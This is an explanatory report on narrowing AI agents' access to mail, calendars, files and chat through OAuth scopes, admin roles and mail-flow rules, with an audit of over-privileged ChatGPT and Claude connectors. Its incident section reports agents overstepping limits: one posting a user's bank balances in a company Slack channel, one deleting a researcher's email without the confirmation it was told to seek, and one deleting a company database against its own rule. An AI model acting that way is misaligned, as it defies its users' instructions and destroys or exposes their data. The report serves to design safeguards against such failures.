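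Assigning these roles is much more work than choosing a file in Google's picker. An application or person with extensive control over the site must send a request to Microsoft Graph, so few organisations will do it for every task. The roles suit a stable arrangement, such as an agent that always works from the same project folder. Giving an application access to a single folder or file also stops that item from inheriting the site's permissions, so later changes to those permissions may not reach it.

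Another permission, `Files.ReadWrite.Selected`, seems closer to Google's picker. The user selects a file, and the application can read and edit it for several hours. The time limit would be useful, but the reference page *Files.ReadWrite.Selected* says that the permission works only for add-ons that open particular file types in Office, and that applications should not use it to call Microsoft Graph directly.

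As with mailboxes, a broader permission defeats a narrow one. If an agent's token includes `Files.Read.All` as well, SharePoint honours that too.

### Sharing one folder or calendar with the agent's own account

No Graph permission restricts an agent to one mail folder. Despite its name, `MailboxFolder.Read` covers all the folders in the mailbox.

Giving the agent its own account avoids this problem. In Outlook, employees can share a single mail folder or calendar with the agent's account, just as they would with a colleague's, and choose whether the agent can edit it or only read it. The agent then needs a delegated permission such as `Mail.Read.Shared`, which covers all mail that its account can access. The account can access only its own mailbox and the shared folder. In the notation above, *P* is large, but *G* is small because *U* is small.

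For example, a user could create a folder called "For the assistant" and a rule that moves messages from three clients into it. This is tidier than forwarding mail to a second Gmail account. The user can also move older messages into the folder so the agent sees whole conversations, and can end the agent's access to a message by moving it out. But the folder contains the originals, so if the agent has permission to edit the folder and deletes a message, there is no other copy in the inbox.

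Organisations used to do this with an ordinary employee account, which meant storing a password for the agent, or with a shared mailbox. Microsoft now has a system of identities designed for agents, Entra Agent ID, which became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *AI Agent Access Guide*. An agent identity cannot have a mailbox on its own, so an organisation can attach a user account to it. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains that this account can have a mailbox and OneDrive storage if the organisation pays for a suitable licence. The account has no password, and Microsoft deletes it when the organisation deletes the agent.

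An agent with its own account does not have to start with access to everything its user can open, but its access can grow without anybody deciding that it should. Many organisations have groups that automatically include every employee, and membership may give access to sites and applications. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a plain "all member users" rule also matched an agent's account. Administrators who know about this problem can add a condition that excludes such accounts.

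Agents can also gain permissions through their blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates them. If an administrator lets agents inherit all allowed permissions, every agent created from the blueprint also gets any permission added to it later. Microsoft recommends individually listing the permissions agents can inherit, starting with the essential ones.

Entra also blocks some permissions for agent identities, even if an administrator wants to approve them. Microsoft's list of blocked permissions includes `Files.Read.All`, `Sites.Read.All` and permissions to manage users and applications. It contains no mail permissions, so it doesn't appear to stop an administrator from letting an agent read or send mail across the whole organisation.

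Entra's rules on administrative roles leave a larger gap. Microsoft doesn't allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, but it does allow other roles, including Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. An agent with the Exchange role could presumably change the settings that restrict its mailbox access, so giving it that role largely defeats their purpose.

### Blocking mail to anyone outside an approved list

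`Mail.Send` lets an agent send mail to anyone. An administrator can restrict recipients with a mail-flow rule, which Exchange applies to outgoing messages. For example, the rule could reject any message from the agent's address unless the recipient belongs to an approved group. Microsoft recommends that administrators decide on restrictions for an agent's external mail.

This is another reason to give an agent its own account. If it sends mail as its user, the mail carries the user's address, so an Exchange rule strict enough for the agent would also stop the user from writing to new people.

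In *How to Set Up an Exchange Online Mailbox for OpenClaw*, Bellavance (2026) describes setting up a shared mailbox for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. This avoided the cost of a user licence, and Exchange roles limited the agent to that mailbox. A mail-flow rule rejected messages to anyone outside an approved group and notified Bellavance of each attempt. To allow a new correspondent, Bellavance only had to add them to the group.

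In a test with a blocked address, Microsoft Graph accepted the message and a copy appeared in the Sent Items folder. Exchange then rejected the message and returned a delivery failure notice to the mailbox. The block worked, but an agent that checks only Sent Items would conclude that it had sent the message. It might then wrongly tell its user that a client knows about a changed meeting.

Bellavance also wanted the agent to check the approved group before sending, so it would learn of a blocked recipient immediately. This required four more permissions, which let the agent read groups and basic details of users and contacts throughout the organisation. Exchange enforces the rule without this check, so an agent that can manage with delayed failure notices doesn't need the extra access.

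### Who can set each limit

Microsoft enforces all the limits in the table on its own servers. They differ mainly in who can set them, and people with a free Outlook.com account can use very few of them.

| Limit | Who sets it at work | Available with a personal account? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing or sending | The developer requests permissions, and an administrator usually approves them | Yes, the user approves or refuses |
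| Chosen mailboxes | An Exchange administrator | No |
| Chosen sites, lists or files | An administrator approves the permission, and somebody with control of the site assigns a role | No |
| One shared mail folder | The owner of the folder, once the agent has an account | No |
| One shared calendar | The owner of the calendar, once the agent has an account | Yes, for reading |
| Approved recipients | An Exchange administrator | No |

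A private user can open a second Outlook.com account for an agent and share a calendar with it. `Calendars.Read.Shared` is available for personal accounts, but Microsoft doesn't list the permission to edit shared calendars as available for them. To limit who the agent can email, the user has to rely on the connector's own checks, or withhold `Mail.Send` and send every draft themselves. Someone who pays for a one-person business subscription is their own administrator and can set most of the other limits if they learn how Exchange works.

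### A scheduling agent with one calendar and a list of colleagues

Suppose a team leader wants an agent to find meeting times on the team's shared calendar and email colleagues to propose them. The agent should be able to read that calendar and no other, and email only colleagues.

| Setting | Who sets it | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own account and mailbox | Administrator | Opening or deleting the team leader's mail |
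| That account has read-only access to the team calendar | Owner of the calendar | Moving a meeting, or reading the team leader's private calendar |
| `Calendars.Read.Shared` is the only calendar permission | Administrator | Changing another calendar that somebody shares with editing rights by accident |
| The mail permissions are `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send`, without `Mail.ReadWrite` | Administrator | Deleting colleagues' replies |
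| The agent has no file permissions | Developer | Attaching a confidential document from SharePoint |
| A mail-flow rule rejects messages to anyone outside a group of colleagues | Administrator | Writing to a client, or to a Maria at another company |
| Automatic staff groups exclude agent accounts | Administrator | Gaining access to whatever those groups can open |

Some of these settings overlap deliberately. If the owner of the team calendar accidentally gives the agent editing rights, the agent's read-only permission still prevents it from changing anything. If an administrator later approves a broader permission, the read-only share still prevents the agent from editing the calendar.

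The agent can propose a meeting but not put it in the team calendar. If that is too inconvenient, an administrator could add `Calendars.ReadWrite`, which covers the agent's own calendar but not shared ones. The agent could then create meetings in its own calendar and invite colleagues. Exchange sends invitations as messages, so the mail-flow rule should also block invitations to outsiders, but the administrator ought to test this.

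Within these limits, the agent can still write to the wrong colleague, propose the wrong day or repeat something it read in the calendar. If an entry says that someone is away for surgery, the agent might mention this to twelve approved recipients while explaining why Thursday won't work. The calendar's owner can prevent that by sharing only free/busy times with the agent, which Outlook allows even though Graph has no equally narrow permission. The agent then can't tell which entries could be moved, as with Google's free/busy scopes.

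The recipient list has drawbacks too. The agent can't write to new employees until somebody adds them to the group, and if a meeting needs an outside supplier, the team leader has to contact them personally. The list is also the same for every task, so a message about one person's appraisal could go to anybody on it. Limiting recipients to the people each task requires would take a different kind of system, such as the research prototype PAuth.

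## Two agents that did unintended things with the access they had

Agents can misuse their access even when nobody tricks them. In 2026, one agent posted its user's bank balances in a company chat and another deleted its user's email, both using access their users had given them. Removing the permission to delete would have saved the email, but it would not have kept the bank balances private, because that agent's access to the bank was already read-only.

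### A bank report in the wrong channel

Shane Mac, who runs a software company, wanted a monthly report on his personal finances. He used Grok Bot, a service from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI that lets a user create several AI agents, called Bots, and give each one a job. Mac set up a "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts, according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. He told the agent to report only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat of his agents.

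On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack, a workplace chat service. The report gave his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product wrote to him, assuming he had meant to post the company's bank balance. This was a natural guess because the message appeared under Mac's name. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, adds that the expenses included septic tank drains for a home gym Mac was building in a barn.

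When Mac complained, the Bot replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there. Deleting it would stop more people from reading it, but his colleagues had already seen it. Mac lost no money, partly because of the read-only limit. An agent that could make payments might have sent some to the wrong place. Afterwards he disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services.

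### Why the finance agent could post in Slack

Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents. In Grok Bot, however, a connection belongs to the user's account, and SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* explains that every Bot can use every connected app. The Bots also share one cloud computer, with the same files and signed-in browser sessions. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to this shared computer.

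The mistake probably happened like this:

1. Mac connected Slack for one agent, which made it available to all of them.
2. He gave the finance agent read-only access to his bank accounts, and it prepared its first report.
3. The agent looked for his "Exec Team" chat and picked the Slack channel with a similar name.
4. Grok Bot sent the message through Mac's Slack connection, which posts as the user and works in any channel where that user can post.
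5. Slack checked whether Mac could post in "Exec-team". He could, so the message went through.

The agent stayed within its technical limits, since the bank connection allowed it to read balances and the Slack connection allowed it to post. Only an instruction limited its reports to Mac, and the agent may well have been trying to follow that instruction when it confused the two chats. If so, stricter wording would not have helped much.

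It would have helped if the agent had posted from its own account. Some Slack apps use a separate bot account that somebody has to invite to a channel, and nobody would have had a reason to invite a personal finance agent to "Exec-team". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, similarly recommends connecting an identity created for the agent instead of somebody's personal login when several people use a connector through a shared channel.

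SpaceXAI keeps the OAuth tokens for Grok Bot's connected apps off the shared computer, and Bots use the apps without receiving the tokens. This makes the tokens harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a Bot from using a working connection to post in the wrong place.

SpaceXAI is open about the sharing. Its *Frequently asked questions* tells users not to rely on separate Bots as a security boundary, and Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, gave the same warning in August, more than a month before the story broke. But the warning is easy to forget. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents the Bots as "AI teammates", and someone who has set up a "CFO" and a few other teammates might expect each to have its own access.

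### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her email although she had told it to confirm first. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists her case among other agent failures. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that Bellavance restricted to a single mailbox. It runs on the user's own computer and can reach email, files, calendars, browsers and financial accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the one being ripped off by your AI agent is you*.

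Such an agent can do more harm if its permissions let it delete messages without moving them to the trash first. Even recovering messages from the trash can be tedious, because the user has to separate the ones the agent put there from the ones they deleted on purpose.

Yue's request for confirmation was an instruction to the model, so the mail service did not enforce it. An instruction like this can fail in at least two ways. During a long job, the software that runs an agent may shorten the earlier conversation to make room for new text, which can remove a rule given at the start. The model may also break a rule that is still in the conversation.

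The second kind of failure seems to have occurred at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding agent running on a Claude model, for system support. ICAEW reports that the agent deleted a company database in nine seconds while the founder, Jeremy Crane, watched, unable to stop it. When Crane asked why, the agent quoted one of its rules, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked, and said it had "violated every principle" it was given.

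A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it, but the agent could quote the rule, so it probably still had access to the rule. The wording also left a gap. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a database is normally a separate operation, so an agent could have followed the quoted sentence exactly and still deleted the data. If the agent's database login had lacked permission to delete, the database would have refused the command regardless of how the rules were worded.

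### How often this happens

These incidents alone aren't enough to estimate how often agents make such mistakes. That would also require knowing how many times agents sent financial reports to the right place or tidied inboxes without trouble.

The best-known cases are not a representative sample. Mac and Yue made their accidents public themselves, and the irony helped the stories spread. Krebs on Security (2026) saw nothing wrong with "a little schadenfreude" about a Meta safety researcher who had trouble with her own agent. An office manager whose agent deletes forty emails is less likely to make the news. Some users never notice a mistake, especially if an agent files a message where they won't see it or sends a plausible but wrong answer.

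Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents had published more than 13,000 screenshots, some showing customer records. This is much stronger evidence than two anecdotes that accidental disclosure happens at many companies. But without the number of screenshots that agents handled correctly, we can't calculate an error rate from it either.

The number of incidents may also rise even as agents become more reliable. Heaton writes that personal agents went from a hobby to a product category in under a year. If ten times as many people use them and each agent makes half as many mistakes, the total number of mistakes is five times higher.

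A single incident can still help a user decide what access to give an agent. *H*(*G*), as defined earlier, is the greatest harm that an agent can do with a grant *G*. Mac's case shows that *H*(*G*) for his combination of permissions was at least as bad as showing his finances to his colleagues. A user can take that into account without knowing how often it happens.

### Which limits would have helped

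The table considers five limits separately and assumes that everything else stayed the same.

| Limit | Would it have stopped Mac's Slack post? | Would it have saved Yue's email? | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | No, the bank access was already read-only | Yes | Help with sorting and clearing the inbox |
| No permission to delete | No | Yes | Deletion, and often labelling and archiving too |
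| Separate connections for each agent | Probably | No, a single agent had all the access it needed | Easy cooperation between agents |
| One fixed destination | Yes | No | Reports sent anywhere else |
| A confirmation prompt that software enforces | Yes, if Mac noticed the channel name | Yes, if Yue checked the messages | Some unattended work |

Read-only access would have stopped Mac's agent only if it had applied to Slack as well as the bank, so that the agent could read channels but not post in them. But the Slack connection presumably existed for some other purpose, and Mac would have lost any help with writing messages there. With read-only mail access, Yue's agent could still have usefully suggested which emails to clear, but she would have had to clear them herself.

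**Removing the permission to delete** is difficult with Google and Microsoft. Gmail has no scope that lets an agent label and archive existing messages but not move them to the trash, and Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` includes deletion. A user who wants the mail service to prevent any deletion of received mail therefore has to give up most of the agent's sorting. Replacing full Gmail access with `gmail.modify` is a compromise that keeps the sorting and means the user can recover received mail from the trash.

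Removing the Bot's permission to delete could have made things slightly worse for Mac. The Bot offered to take down its own post, which it could not have done without permission to delete Slack messages. Mac could have deleted the post himself, but only once he knew about it.

Limits on a connector also work only if the agent has no other way into the account. If an agent can use a browser where its user is signed in to Gmail, it can click "Delete" there, whatever scopes its Gmail connector has. SpaceXAI warns administrators that blocking an app in Grok Bot does not block the service's website. Changing one mail scope may not be enough to restrict an agent as broadly connected as OpenClaw can be.

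**Separate connections for each agent** would have kept Mac's finance agent from accessing Slack. In Grok Bot, this would probably require a second account, because all the Bots on one account share their apps and logins. Mac would have had to manage two accounts, and his agents would have lost the ability to pass work to each other through shared files.

Even this might not have been enough, because agents with separate connections can't use each other's permissions but can still send each other information. The finance agent was supposed to post its report in a group chat of Mac's agents. If the agent with the Slack connection was in that chat, it would have received the balances too, and could have repeated them in Slack when answering a colleague's question about the budget.

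**A fixed destination** suits Mac's task best, because every report goes to the same place and the model doesn't need to choose it. Mac could have picked the private chat once and had ordinary software deliver every report there. Rho's *Introducing*, an announcement of a banking tool for companies, describes a similar arrangement in which the customer chooses a Slack channel and the tool posts the company's cash balances there each day. The customer can still choose the wrong channel, but only during setup, when they are presumably paying attention.

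Fixing the destination causes little inconvenience for a monthly report but much more for a general assistant. If Mac asked his finance agent to send a figure to his accountant, the agent would have to refuse unless he first added the accountant as a destination. A fixed destination would not have helped Yue, because deleting a message doesn't send anything.

A confirmation prompt could have stopped both accidents if software held the action until the user approved it. For Mac, this would have meant about one click a month. The prompt would need to show the destination clearly, since a user in a hurry could easily approve a post to "Exec-team" thinking it was the private chat.

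Grok Bot has prompts of this kind. SpaceXAI says that, by default, Bots prepare outgoing emails and Slack messages as drafts for the user to review, although users can turn this off. Mac's report went out anyway. He may have turned the drafts off, the agent may have posted through the browser, or SpaceXAI may have introduced the default later. Users can also add an "Ask first" rule for an action such as posting, and SpaceXAI says the rule always stops actions that match it.

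Approval prompts work poorly for jobs that run while the user is away. In Grok Bot, an approval request from a scheduled job expires after about 30 minutes, so a report that is ready at three in the morning may have to wait until the user asks for it again. SpaceXAI accepts this kind of delay for the email address that users can create for their Bots. An email that a scheduled job writes from that address stays a draft until the user presses "Send", and no setting changes this.

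Confirmation would have been more of a burden for Yue than for Mac. An agent that asks before every deletion saves little time in a large inbox, and one that asks once for permission to delete 400 messages gives the user a long list to check. A reasonable compromise might be to let the agent archive freely but require approval for each batch of deletions, with the senders and subjects visible. Watching the agent work is no substitute for approval. Crane was watching at PocketOS, but nine seconds was not long enough to intervene.

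### Harm from combining narrow permissions

Each of Mac's two permissions was fairly modest. Let *B* be the permission to read his bank accounts and *S* the permission to post in his company's Slack. With *B* alone, the agent could misread a balance and worry him for no reason. With *S* alone, it could post something foolish, but it would have no bank details to reveal. With both, it could read the balances and then post them, a sequence that neither permission allows by itself. The worst case for the combination can therefore be worse than the two separate worst cases added together:

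*H*(*B* ∪ *S*) > *H*(*B*) + *H*(*S*).

This is why reviewing one connection at a time can miss the danger. Slack's consent screen describes what the app can do in Slack, but not that the user connected a bank last month, because Slack doesn't have that information. The bank can't see where the balances go after the agent reads them. Only the user and the company that runs the agent can see both connections.

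The number of possible leaks grows quickly as an agent gains access to more services. Suppose an assistant can read a bank account, a mailbox, a calendar and a file store, and can send information through Slack, email and calendar invitations. Private information could then reach the wrong people by 4 × 3 = 12 routes. Connecting one more messaging app adds four routes, although the user approves only one new permission. A finance agent that can read only the bank account and write only to its user has only one route, the intended one.

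Simon Willison, a software developer, calls a similar problem the "lethal trifecta". Tech Policy Press explains that the term describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Mac's accident happened without untrusted content, so giving an agent both private data and a way to send it out isn't safe even if the agent never reads hostile text.

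Heaton points out that an agent with access to a work mailbox could just as easily leak information in the opposite direction, from the company into a personal chat. An employer that has carefully limited what the agent can do in the mailbox may not know that the same agent can also use the employee's family group chat.

Mac closed all these routes by disconnecting everything, but he also ended the monthly report and whatever else his agents did with his calendars and payments. Disconnecting only Slack would have prevented a repeat of this accident, as long as he also signed out of Slack in the shared browser. Disconnecting only the bank would have prevented it too, but would also have ended the report. Deleting the finance agent would not have been enough, because SpaceXAI warns that a deleted Bot's files and logins may remain on the shared computer, where the other Bots can still use them.

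## Why connectors ask for more access than their functions need

Users approve permissions that none of a connector's functions use, because the connector requests them together with the ones it needs. In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported excess permissions of this kind in six of nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added functions that use much of the extra access.

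### Six over-privileged connectors

The audit had three steps.

1. Zhu and colleagues recorded the permissions that each connector requested during setup and the actions it offered.
2. They used MiniScope, a method for finding the smallest set of scopes, to work out which permissions those actions required.
3. They counted the API methods that each set of permissions allowed. A method is a single operation, such as listing messages or deleting an event.

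| Connector | Methods under the requested permissions | Methods under the smallest sufficient permissions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had permission to change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only. The extra Dropbox permissions exposed sharing details and information about collaborators, which puts privacy at more risk than the files. Claude's Drive connector had an optional scope to change and delete files.

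Zhu and colleagues' table has a row labelled "Google Storage", but its figures are probably for Google Drive, because the text describes an over-privileged Drive connector for Claude and no other row fits. The two are separate products, and the paper covers both elsewhere.

The three remaining connectors had no excess. They were ChatGPT's connector for the same Google product and Claude's connectors for Gmail and Calendar.

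The Notion figures show a weakness in this measure. Both Notion connectors could call all 32 methods that Zhu and colleagues had catalogued, so both tokens allowed the same damage. ChatGPT's excess was larger only because its connector offered fewer functions. A company can therefore reduce a connector's excess by adding functions, without removing any access. The measure also treats reading a label the same as deleting a message.

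Nobody seems to have published a similar count across many apps or MCP servers in 2025 or 2026. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examines flaws in how servers implement OAuth, not how many scopes they request. It cites research showing that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is making the request. Such a server might use one person's broad grant to carry out another person's requests.

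### What the connectors can do now

ChatGPT gained write actions for Google and Microsoft apps in March 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list drafting Outlook emails, creating Google documents and scheduling meetings as examples. Updated Notion and Dropbox connectors followed two weeks later, with write actions where the service supports them. In company and university workspaces, these actions stay off until an administrator enables them. ChatGPT can also send email. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter checked a message in the chat, clicked "Allow" and received it seconds later.

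ChatGPT requests `gmail.modify` and `calendar.events`, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). OpenAI's Chinese-language help page, *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, also lists several read-only Drive scopes, and the full `drive` scope for actions that create, change, share or delete files.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT requests the scopes needed for whichever actions a workspace has enabled. This could reduce its access to Drive, because a workspace that allows only reading can do without the `drive` scope. For Gmail, however, `gmail.modify` is the only scope on the list. If the list is complete, a workspace that allows ChatGPT only to read mail still has to approve a scope that also permits sending and trashing it.

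The gap between the access requested and the access needed is smaller, or may be gone, in workspaces that use the write actions. ChatGPT could read, draft and send mail with `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, so `gmail.modify` is excessive unless ChatGPT also labels or trashes messages. `calendar.events.owned` would be enough to edit events if a user only changes calendars they own.

Claude has changed in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it can now send, reply to and forward emails, edit calendar events, and share, move and trash Drive files. Zhu and colleagues counted the permission to change files as excess, but Claude now has functions that use it. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists 24 tools, including one that trashes whole threads and one that creates filters.

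These updates narrowed the gap between permissions and functions, but they made accidents easier, because a confused model now has tools for actions that the token already allowed but the model previously had no way to take. Both companies rely on confirmation prompts to limit this risk. Claude asks before each action by default, although the owners of company accounts can let members turn some of these prompts off. Since June 2026, the default in ChatGPT workspaces has been for ChatGPT to read without asking and request approval for "important actions", such as those that are hard to undo or might expose sensitive information.

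The email software company Fyxer reports that Anthropic described Claude on one documentation page as only reading and searching Gmail, but said elsewhere that Claude could also create drafts. Anyone who repeats the audit will have to decide which description of a connector to believe.

### Coarse scopes and unpredictable tasks

Coarse scopes are a well-documented cause of excess permission. Gmail, for example, has no draft-only scope. But coarse scopes can't explain the audit's figures, because Zhu and colleagues compared each connector with the smallest set of scopes the provider offered that would cover its functions.

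Let *F* be the methods that a connector's functions use, *M* the methods that the smallest sufficient scopes allow, and *G* the methods that the requested scopes allow. If *G* contains *M*, and *M* contains *F*, the total excess has two parts:

|*G*| − |*F*| = (|*G*| − |*M*|) + (|*M*| − |*F*|).

A developer could remove some of a connector's excess access by requesting less. For ChatGPT's Gmail connector, that portion was 18 methods (50 − 32). Only the provider can remove the rest, by offering finer scopes, and the audit doesn't count it.

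Claude's Gmail connector used to have this second problem. Fyxer describes a period when Claude could create drafts but not send them, although Google's consent screen mentioned sending. Anthropic explained that it had not enabled sending. A connector like this can have no excess access by the audit's measure, because Google offers no narrower permission.

Because an assistant's tasks are unpredictable, a connector has good reason to request permission for everything its functions can do, but not for anything more. If ChatGPT had no function for deleting events, no task could have used its permission to delete them, though the developer may have been planning to add that function.

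### Permissions for functions that come later

Adding scopes to a connector usually means getting it approved again. Customers of Okta, which makes login and automation software for companies, have to reauthorise an existing Gmail connection before any change in scopes takes effect, according to Okta's *Scopes for Gmail connector cards*.

Requesting more scopes later can disrupt a large organisation. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI widened the scopes that ChatGPT requests for Outlook, SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft administrators had to approve the new scopes, and until they did, new users could have trouble connecting. A company that adds functions five times a year might need its customers' approval five times, or once if it requests every scope at the start.

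OpenAI widened the Microsoft scopes two days before it announced the write actions, which administrators still had to enable. A workspace could therefore approve permission to write and never use it. OpenAI said it made the change to support additional actions. It may also have wanted to spare customers repeated approvals, but that is an inference.

xAI, which develops the Grok assistant, does mention prompts as a reason. According to xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, Grok starts with `gmail.readonly`. If an organisation enables tools for drafting, labelling and trashing, Grok requests `gmail.modify` alone "to avoid duplicate permission prompts". But `gmail.modify` already includes everything in `gmail.readonly`, so leaving out the narrower scope doesn't increase Grok's access. It shows that xAI wants fewer prompts, but not that it requests unnecessary access to get them.

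xAI's system has a different weakness. Grok requests `gmail.send` only if an organisation enables the tools for sending, which looks like a separate safeguard. But `gmail.modify` allows sending too. An organisation that enables drafting and leaves sending off has still given Grok a token that can send mail.

A connector can add scopes later without breaking its existing functions. Some of the actions OpenAI added to its Slack connector in June 2026 required new scopes. Workspaces that did not approve these scopes could keep using the existing functions that didn't need them.

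### One credential for a whole platform

n8n is an automation platform that lets people connect services by building workflows from ready-made blocks, with little or no code. Its standard Gmail credential requests a broad set of scopes regardless of which blocks the user needs.

A developer described this problem in the forum thread *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*. To send mail and manage a calendar, the developer had listed only `gmail.send` and two Calendar scopes in Google's settings. Google detected four more scopes, including full access to Gmail, and the developer concluded that n8n was adding them. The developer wrote that Google would not approve the app with more than the minimum scopes. The thread closed without a solution.

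In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, another n8n user, sondre, wanted to let n8n read mail but not send it. The connection failed unless sondre approved every requested permission. Other participants suggested a custom credential with only a read-only scope, but that required building every request by hand instead of using the ready-made Gmail blocks. sondre reasonably asked why the built-in version couldn't have a read-only setting.

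The forum users document what n8n does, but its reasons mostly have to be inferred. One credential that works with every Gmail block is simpler to set up and support than several narrow ones. A participant in the second thread also pointed out that the ready-made blocks are meant for less technical people, who may not know which scopes they need.

Other platforms have moved in both directions:

- Okta (2025) began letting customers choose custom scopes for its Gmail connector in March 2025.
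- n8n added custom scopes for Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint in version 2.25.1, according to NewReleases' *github n8n-io/n8n n8n@2.25.1*. It is unclear whether users can now narrow its Gmail credential as well.
- UiPath, another automation company, introduced mandatory scopes for its Gmail, Outlook, and OneDrive and SharePoint connectors in late 2025, as UiPath's *Integration Service release notes* record.
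- Auth0, a login service, replaced individual Google permissions with bundles. A customer, dkobiatw, in *Readonly Gmail Scope in Google Social Login Is No Longer Available*, objected that this removed the choice of read-only Gmail access.

A platform may also use a broader scope than the provider requires. Nylas sells developers a common interface to several mail and calendar services. Its *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference* lists `calendar.readonly` for checking when somebody is free, but that scope also exposes the events themselves. Google's `calendar.freebusy` scope would be enough to check the user's own availability.

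None of this proves that shared credentials caused the excess permissions in ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors. But ChatGPT's current Gmail connector looks similar, because it uses one scope for every Gmail action.

### Google's review tiers

Google divides scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted ones. Restricted scopes give wide access to user data, and an app needs Google's approval before it can offer them to the public. Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes the main steps:

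1. The developer declares every scope and explains why narrower ones would not be enough.
2. The developer records a video that shows the consent screen and the function that uses each sensitive or restricted scope.
3. Google reviews the application. The whole process can take several weeks.
4. If the app can access restricted data from or through a server, an independent assessor approved by Google checks its security. The developer has to repeat this assessment at least every 12 months.

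Sensitive scopes also require verification, but not the annual assessment that restricted scopes do, so developers have a good reason to avoid restricted scopes. For example, an app that only sends mail can use `gmail.send`, which EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* lists as sensitive rather than restricted.

An assistant that reads mail needs a restricted scope, and the assessment rule for restricted scopes gives its developer little reason to request a narrower one. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists `gmail.metadata`, `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and full access. An assistant that sees only senders and subject lines therefore falls under the same assessment rule as one that can permanently delete the whole mailbox. The same problem exists in Drive, where `drive.readonly` and `drive` are both restricted.

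The rules may encourage developers to request access before they need it. If a developer adds a restricted scope that the last assessment did not cover, the app may need another assessment. Starting with `gmail.readonly` and adding `gmail.modify` six months later could therefore cost more than requesting `gmail.modify` from the beginning.

This incentive follows from the rules, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic acted on it. Google also weakens the incentive by requiring developers to justify each scope, as the n8n developer discovered. It is unclear how OpenAI justified Gmail permissions that its read-only connector did not use. OpenAI may have had other features that needed them.

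The assessment could explain at most two of the six cases in the audit, ChatGPT's Gmail connector and Claude's Drive connector. The other cases fall outside it because no Calendar scope is restricted and Google's tiers don't apply to Notion or Dropbox. Claude's Gmail connector had no excess access, even though the same Google rules apply to it.

Google doesn't require this review for apps that a developer uses personally or shares with a few acquaintances, apps in testing, or apps that an organisation builds for its own staff. Someone who builds an agent for their own mailbox can therefore request full access without explaining why. They just have to click past a warning that Google has not verified the app.

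### Requesting a scope when the user first needs it

Developers have a fair case for requesting every permission at the start. The user is at the screen and expects questions about access, and every function works afterwards. If a connector needs a new permission later, there may be nobody to approve it. ChatGPT, for example, can run a task whenever a matching email arrives in Gmail. Missing permissions can also be hard to diagnose. OpenAI warns that some Google sign-ins fail before ChatGPT receives useful information about which scope Google blocked.

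Even so, a connector can wait to request many scopes until it needs them. In Google's guide for Chat apps, the app checks which scopes the user has granted and prompts for a missing one. For the example task, a connector could start with `gmail.readonly`, request `calendar.freebusy` when the user first asks about a free hour, and request `gmail.compose`, which also permits sending mail, when the user first wants to save a draft. The user would then see why each permission is needed, and someone who never asks for a draft would not give the assistant permission to send mail.

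Requesting scopes only as they are needed doesn't have to interrupt users often. A user approves each scope only once while the grant lasts, so a connector with four scopes that requests one at the start can ask at most three more times. This is more work in organisations where an administrator has to approve each new scope, so it may make sense there to request the scopes together for functions the organisation has already decided to use.

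Unattended tasks are harder, but the user is usually present when they set one up. The connector could then request the permissions the task will probably need.

Scopes accumulate even when they are requested gradually, as with the step-up requests in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the protocol, lists a similar problem with MCP servers, where new features add scopes that nobody removes when the features are dropped. It gives no figures on how common this is.

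OpenAI's SharePoint connector shows how such permissions could be left behind after a feature is retired. In April 2026, OpenAI began moving a feature that synced SharePoint content for a whole workspace from delegated to application permissions. It said the sync would then no longer depend only on the files one administrator could see. In October it retired the feature. Administrators who approved those permissions can check in Entra whether they are still in place.

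## MiniScope, a method for finding the smallest set of scopes

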